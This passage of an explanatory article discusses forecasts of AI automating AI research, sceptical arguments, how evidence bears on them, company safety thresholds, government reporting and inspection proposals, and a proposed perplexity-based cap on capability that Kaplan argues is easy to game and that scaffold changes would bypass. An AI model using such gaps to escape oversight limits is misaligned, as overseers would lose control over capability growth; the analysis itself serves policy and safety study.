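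Field and colleagues also asked participants in the 2025 interviews what would change their minds, and some of the answers can be checked against later results. One company researcher suggested that AI might be five doublings away from handling 40-hour tasks. At four months per doubling, AI would handle tasks of about five hours in spring 2026 and reach 40 hours in spring 2027. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about 16 hours by spring 2026, more than six months ahead of that schedule. Another participant said that an AI training a model with seven billion weights almost without human help would be a meaningful sign. The agents in A-Evolve-Training have since post-trained a model with 30 billion weights, although people built the starting setup.

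The PhD student set a harder milestone, in which an AI would propose a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. The student expected such advances within one or two years. A-Evolve-Training worked at the right scale, but its agents mostly adjusted existing methods. So far, forecasters have been better at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do than at predicting how much this would speed up research or when AI would have important new ideas.

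### The case for slower progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known sceptical view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and institutions adapted to them.

Kapoor also took part in a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), adapts two models of slower progress from his work. In one, based on Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. In the other, the "expanding pie", people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

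In the earlier example of a 100-day project, the six days spent checking the AI's code were new work that didn't exist before AI wrote the code. If each advance creates new work like this, AI could eventually do almost everything on today's list of research tasks while people remained essential. This is a serious problem for figures such as the 26% of research that Claude leads at Anthropic, because they measure AI against a fixed list.

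Sceptics also argue that the tasks AI has automated so far are unusually easy to describe, to separate from other work, and to score, so rapid progress through them may only bring AI sooner to the tasks where it gets stuck. Kapoor's later work with Kirgis and colleagues supports this argument. Their agents handled the engineering well but judged their own ideas badly, though the work covered only two research questions.

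John Thickstun of Cornell University has a different reason for doubt. In an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times, he said that prominent researchers have tried for years to get models to train and improve AI systems, with minor improvements but no big creative leaps. TasteVal's results fit his description, since neither the models nor the human experts invented anything. But Claude Opus 5.5 needed less compute than the experts, so many small improvements might be enough to speed up AI research. AI has long helped to build AI, which shows that a feedback loop can be weak, but it may not stay weak.

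Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, replies that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps. He cites Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing more and more of the research. This evidence isn't enough to resolve his disagreement with Thickstun, because AI could do most of the work and still produce only small improvements.

Even full automation of AI research might change the rest of the world slowly. Some of the workshop's participants thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of data from each new field, and that in many fields even the best experts have to run one slow experiment after another. In Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly called the real world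 "way messier" than the board games his company's earlier systems had taught themselves to play. Such a delay would give governments time to react. The participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing for it.

### Why the same evidence supports both sides

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain unwelcome results. In 2025, for example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer and predicted that the models would soon catch up. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see the start of an acceleration, and those who expect slow progress say that only the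 easy tasks have been automated.

Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 can also be read both ways. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet its models improved at the usual rate. A sceptic can say Amdahl's law predicts this, while someone who expects an explosion can say the loop was still too weak and point to the faster progress at Anthropic.

Evidence favours one theory over another only if the two predict different things. In general,

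new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if A is true / chance of the result if B is true)

Suppose someone thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. If AI has a 90% chance of soon passing a set of coding tests under the fast theory and a 75% chance under the slow theory, a pass raises their confidence in fast progress only from 50% to 55%. If the chances that AI will choose good research topics are 90% and 10%, a success raises it from 50% to 90%. Most published results are like the coding tests and barely help to distinguish the theories. Even a result like the second is weaker evidence if people whose theory made it unlikely can say afterwards that they had expected it.

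The most informative results may also come late. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. They warn that there may be little evidence about the top of the ladder until shortly before full automation. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two steps, a gap that made the dispute hard to settle. TasteVal and METR's November tests have since begun to measure parts of them.

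Some of the disagreement comes from intuition rather than evidence. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one member compared his forecast for the coding milestone with Kokotajlo's. The two use the same model with somewhat different inputs. He guessed that their biggest difference outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far progress in coding agents would go.

### Thresholds and limits

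Several AI companies have safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model can automate enough AI research, though Toner and colleagues consider these frameworks immature. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one test for the highest level of self-improvement was whether AI could sustain progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. The doubling METR estimated at Anthropic would fall well short of that. A weakness of speed-based thresholds is that a company can confirm it has crossed one only after months of very fast progress.

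A threshold based on ability could give an earlier warning, but it is harder to define. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. A benchmark score is easy to check, for instance, but a model might reach it without being much use in research. The participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea. One former company researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

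Toner and colleagues suggest signs that don't depend on a single test. A company might devote more compute to experiments designed by AI than to those designed by people, or stop hiring junior engineers while still recruiting scientists. It might also keep its best models to itself for longer. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, partly to avoid helping competitors. The most useful sign for settling the dispute may be whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work, as the expanding-pie model predicts, or run out of things that only people can do.

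Outsiders can see few of these signs today. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their methods improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants, and limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Toner and colleagues add that strict reporting laws might backfire, because company lawyers could stop staff from sharing information as freely as they do now.

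A warning also helps only if somebody is ready to act on it. Anthropic's research agenda includes the question of how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that would apply before an explosion began. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Pachocki suggested measuring this by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

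perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next)

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that actually follow, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Better prediction lowers the perplexity. An agreement could therefore set a minimum perplexity and lower it in steps.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is plausible because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics and programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached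 the limit could keep improving its models this way.

The limit would not apply to changes to the scaffold. Such changes can make an agent much more capable, as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they don't change the model's weights, so its perplexity stays the same.
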